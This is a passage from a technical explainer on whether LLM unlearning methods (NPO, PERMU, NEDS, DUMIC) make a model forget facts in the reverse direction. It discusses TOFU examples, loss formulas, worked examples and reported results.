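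A method that works on one topic may fail on another. Peleg and colleagues also trained Llama to forget four topics at once, with reverse questions for each. After NPO, the model revealed none of the facts about Steve Jobs's illness in reverse, 12% of those about Challenger, and 92% of those about the Salem witch trials. The Salem figure was also 92% after gradient difference and PDU, compared with 96% for the original model and zero after JensUn. The Salem answers may be easy to guess, since few other events involved accusations of witchcraft in 1692. The retain set for that topic also includes questions about other places called Salem, which may have helped the model retain the name.

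### Forget sets that already mix directions

Some forget sets contain unlabelled reverse questions. In TOFU, most questions name an invented author and ask for an attribute, but some give attributes and ask for the name. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows one that asks for the full name of the author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991 who writes in the genre of leadership. The answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists a similar question in its forget data, which asks for the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956.

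These questions combine a birthplace with a date and sometimes a genre, so they are not exact inverses of any one fact, but they do train the model against producing the author's name. TOFU's answers are also often full sentences that repeat the name, so gradient ascent makes the name less likely even when the question asks for something else. A low reverse score after unlearning on TOFU would therefore not show that forgetting had spread from forward questions.

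Including a reverse question in the unlearning data also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop giving the name. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* includes an example in which a model trained with NPO still answers with the Taipei author's name, with the first part repeated.

Unlearning on TOFU can also hide the names of authors whom the model should remember. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in a single prompt. Unlearned models that had done well on TOFU treated both authors as forgotten or both as retained. One model trained to refuse replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. Training on retain examples that combine questions this way might prevent these failures, but training on single questions about retained authors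 evidently did not.

### PERMU

*Erasing Without Remembering* rejects labelling every rewording of a question because it takes too much work. Its method, PERMU, is meant to make forgetting spread by changing what the model learns from each forward question.

PERMU first measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to each token in the question. The prediction is usually most sensitive to the subject's tokens, in this case "Prince Charles". PERMU then adds random noise to the embeddings of those tokens, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The noise obscures the subject, so the prediction shifts from factual answers towards words that only fit the grammar.

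Next, PERMU subtracts the clean prediction from the noisy one. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Next word | Clean | Noisy | Noisy minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| William | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Harry | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

Finally, the method converts the differences into valid probabilities and trains the model to move its prediction for the ordinary, noise-free question towards them. "William" ends up with the lowest probability, and the model answers as if it didn't recognise Charles.

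Subtraction helps with paraphrased answers because it lowers the probability of every answer that the clean model favoured, not just the listed one. However, this includes answers that were not meant to be forgotten. For example, PERMU makes Harry's name less likely because he is also Charles's son. A model that learns not to recognise Charles in one question may also lose other facts about him, so the retain set should include some of those facts.

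PERMU has no obvious way to affect the answer to "Who is the father of Prince William?" The question doesn't mention Charles, so a failure to recognise his name in the input doesn't matter, and PERMU never trains against his name as an answer. The researchers explain how noise prevents recall in the middle layers and how subtraction suppresses paraphrases, but both explanations concern questions about the original subject. The forgetting could still spread if the model used the same representation of Charles to read and produce his name, but Wang and Sun found that ordinary models lack this shared representation. Any such effect can only be modest, because PERMU's reverse score was only a little below that of gradient ascent.

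Running PERMU on the reverse question as well would be a more direct fix. The sensitive tokens would then be "Prince William", and the subtraction would lower the probability of "Charles".

### NEDS

NEDS also trains only on forward questions, but its main addition protects facts instead of removing them. For each target fact, Dahal and colleagues collect nearby facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database of triples linked by the entities they share. They keep the ten that are most similar in meaning to the target and write a question for each. The loss then combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on these neighbours:

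$$L_{NEDS} = L_{NPO} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n\,\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\big]$$

Here x_n and y_n are the question and answer for neighbour n, and w_n is its weight. If the target is that Charles has a son called William, the neighbours might include the names of Charles's mother and William's wife.

This loss doesn't target the reverse answer and could even preserve it. The fact that William's father is Charles is as close to the target in the graph as a fact can be, and very similar in meaning, so a selection rule based on those two measures would tend to rank it highly. Dahal and colleagues describe the neighbours as related but distinct facts, which leaves open whether an inverse counts as distinct. If it does, NEDS would train the model to keep the reverse answer, which the benchmark counts as a failure to unlearn.

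The paper's nearest thing to a reason for carry-over is a lemma about how far an update spreads. Let z_i be the model's internal representation of the target question and z_j that of another question. If an update Δθ to the weights moves z_i by Δz_i, then

$$\|\Delta z_j\| \;\ge\; \|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_j - z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

where L limits how quickly the model's sensitivity to its weights varies from one input to another. Suppose the target's representation moves by 1 and L‖Δθ‖ is 2. Any question within a distance of 0.5 must then move as well. At 0.4, for example, it moves by at least 0.2. Beyond 0.5, the lemma guarantees nothing.

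This does not explain forgetting in reverse. The lemma gives no reason to think that the reverse question lies within that distance, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found that the states for a fact's two directions did not resemble each other in the models it examined. A shift in the representation also need not cause forgetting, since it could make "Prince Charles" more likely. As Dahal and colleagues note, the lemma holds for any update, so it applies equally to plain NPO. They use the lemma to argue that neighbouring facts need protection.

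NEDS caused more reverse forgetting than NPO on Llama but less on Mistral, so the measured scores don't show that protecting neighbours spreads forgetting.

### Removing the facts that support the target

A third approach adds other facts to the forget set. Deep unlearning aims to leave no facts from which anyone could deduce the target, so it needs a way to find such facts in a real model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DUMIC, which uses three stages to find them.

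The search starts from one entity in the target fact and tries to reach the other. At each step, DUMIC prompts the model for information about the current entity and collects the names in the output. It adds names that are missing from the output but likely according to the model's intermediate layers. It then prompts the model for whether and how each name relates to the current entity. The search takes 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 on Gemma4-31B.

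In the second stage, another language model checks whether the facts on each path together support the target. DUMIC also drops facts that the model being unlearned can't confidently pick out in a multiple-choice question.

The last stage chooses which facts to remove. It looks for a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Charles's child is William, and the search finds two paths:

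| Path | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Through Harry | Charles is Harry's father (0.95) | Harry is William's brother (0.90) |
| Through Diana | Diana was Charles's wife (0.98) | Diana was William's mother (0.96) |

The minimum cut selects the second fact from each path, with a total weight of 1.86. The developer then unlearns these two facts along with the target, using gradient ascent, NPO or another method. The model should no longer be able to infer that William is Charles's child, but it also loses the name of William's mother.

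The inverse fact, that William's father is Charles, would be a one-step path. If DUMIC included it, every cut would have to contain it, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether DUMIC includes it. The search keeps only paths of at least a minimum length, which could exclude the inverse fact. A direct check from Charles to William might also return only the target fact, which DUMIC leaves out of the supporting facts. They add missing inverse relations to the graph they use for evaluation, but they don't test reverse questions.

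Their main experiment used 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each model. On Qwen, the cut increased the forget set from 100 to 236 examples. Removing every supporting fact would have required 616 examples. The table shows the results with gradient ascent. The first score measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting paths, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all broken). The second is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

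| Facts removed | Paths weakened, Qwen | Neighbours unchanged, Qwen | Paths weakened, Gemma | Neighbours unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Removing every supporting fact ruined Gemma, whose score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. The cut avoided this, but part of its advantage on Qwen came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples, its path score rose from 0.80 to 0.87, more than half of the way to the cut's 0.93, and 86% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same. Compared with this larger set, choosing supporting facts therefore raised the path score by about 0.06 but lowered the share of unchanged neighbouring answers by 11 percentage points.

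The 100 targets may include inverse pairs, because the researchers chose the facts with the most supporting paths, and a fact and its inverse should have similar numbers of paths. If so, even the targets-only runs unlearned some facts in both directions.

A developer using DUMIC to remove a reverse answer could add the inverse fact by hand, but the order of the names would matter because DUMIC turns each target into a sentence before unlearning it. Unlearning "William's father is Charles" trains the model not to give Charles's name after William's. "Charles is William's father" states the same fact but puts Charles first, so unlearning it mainly repeats the forward training.
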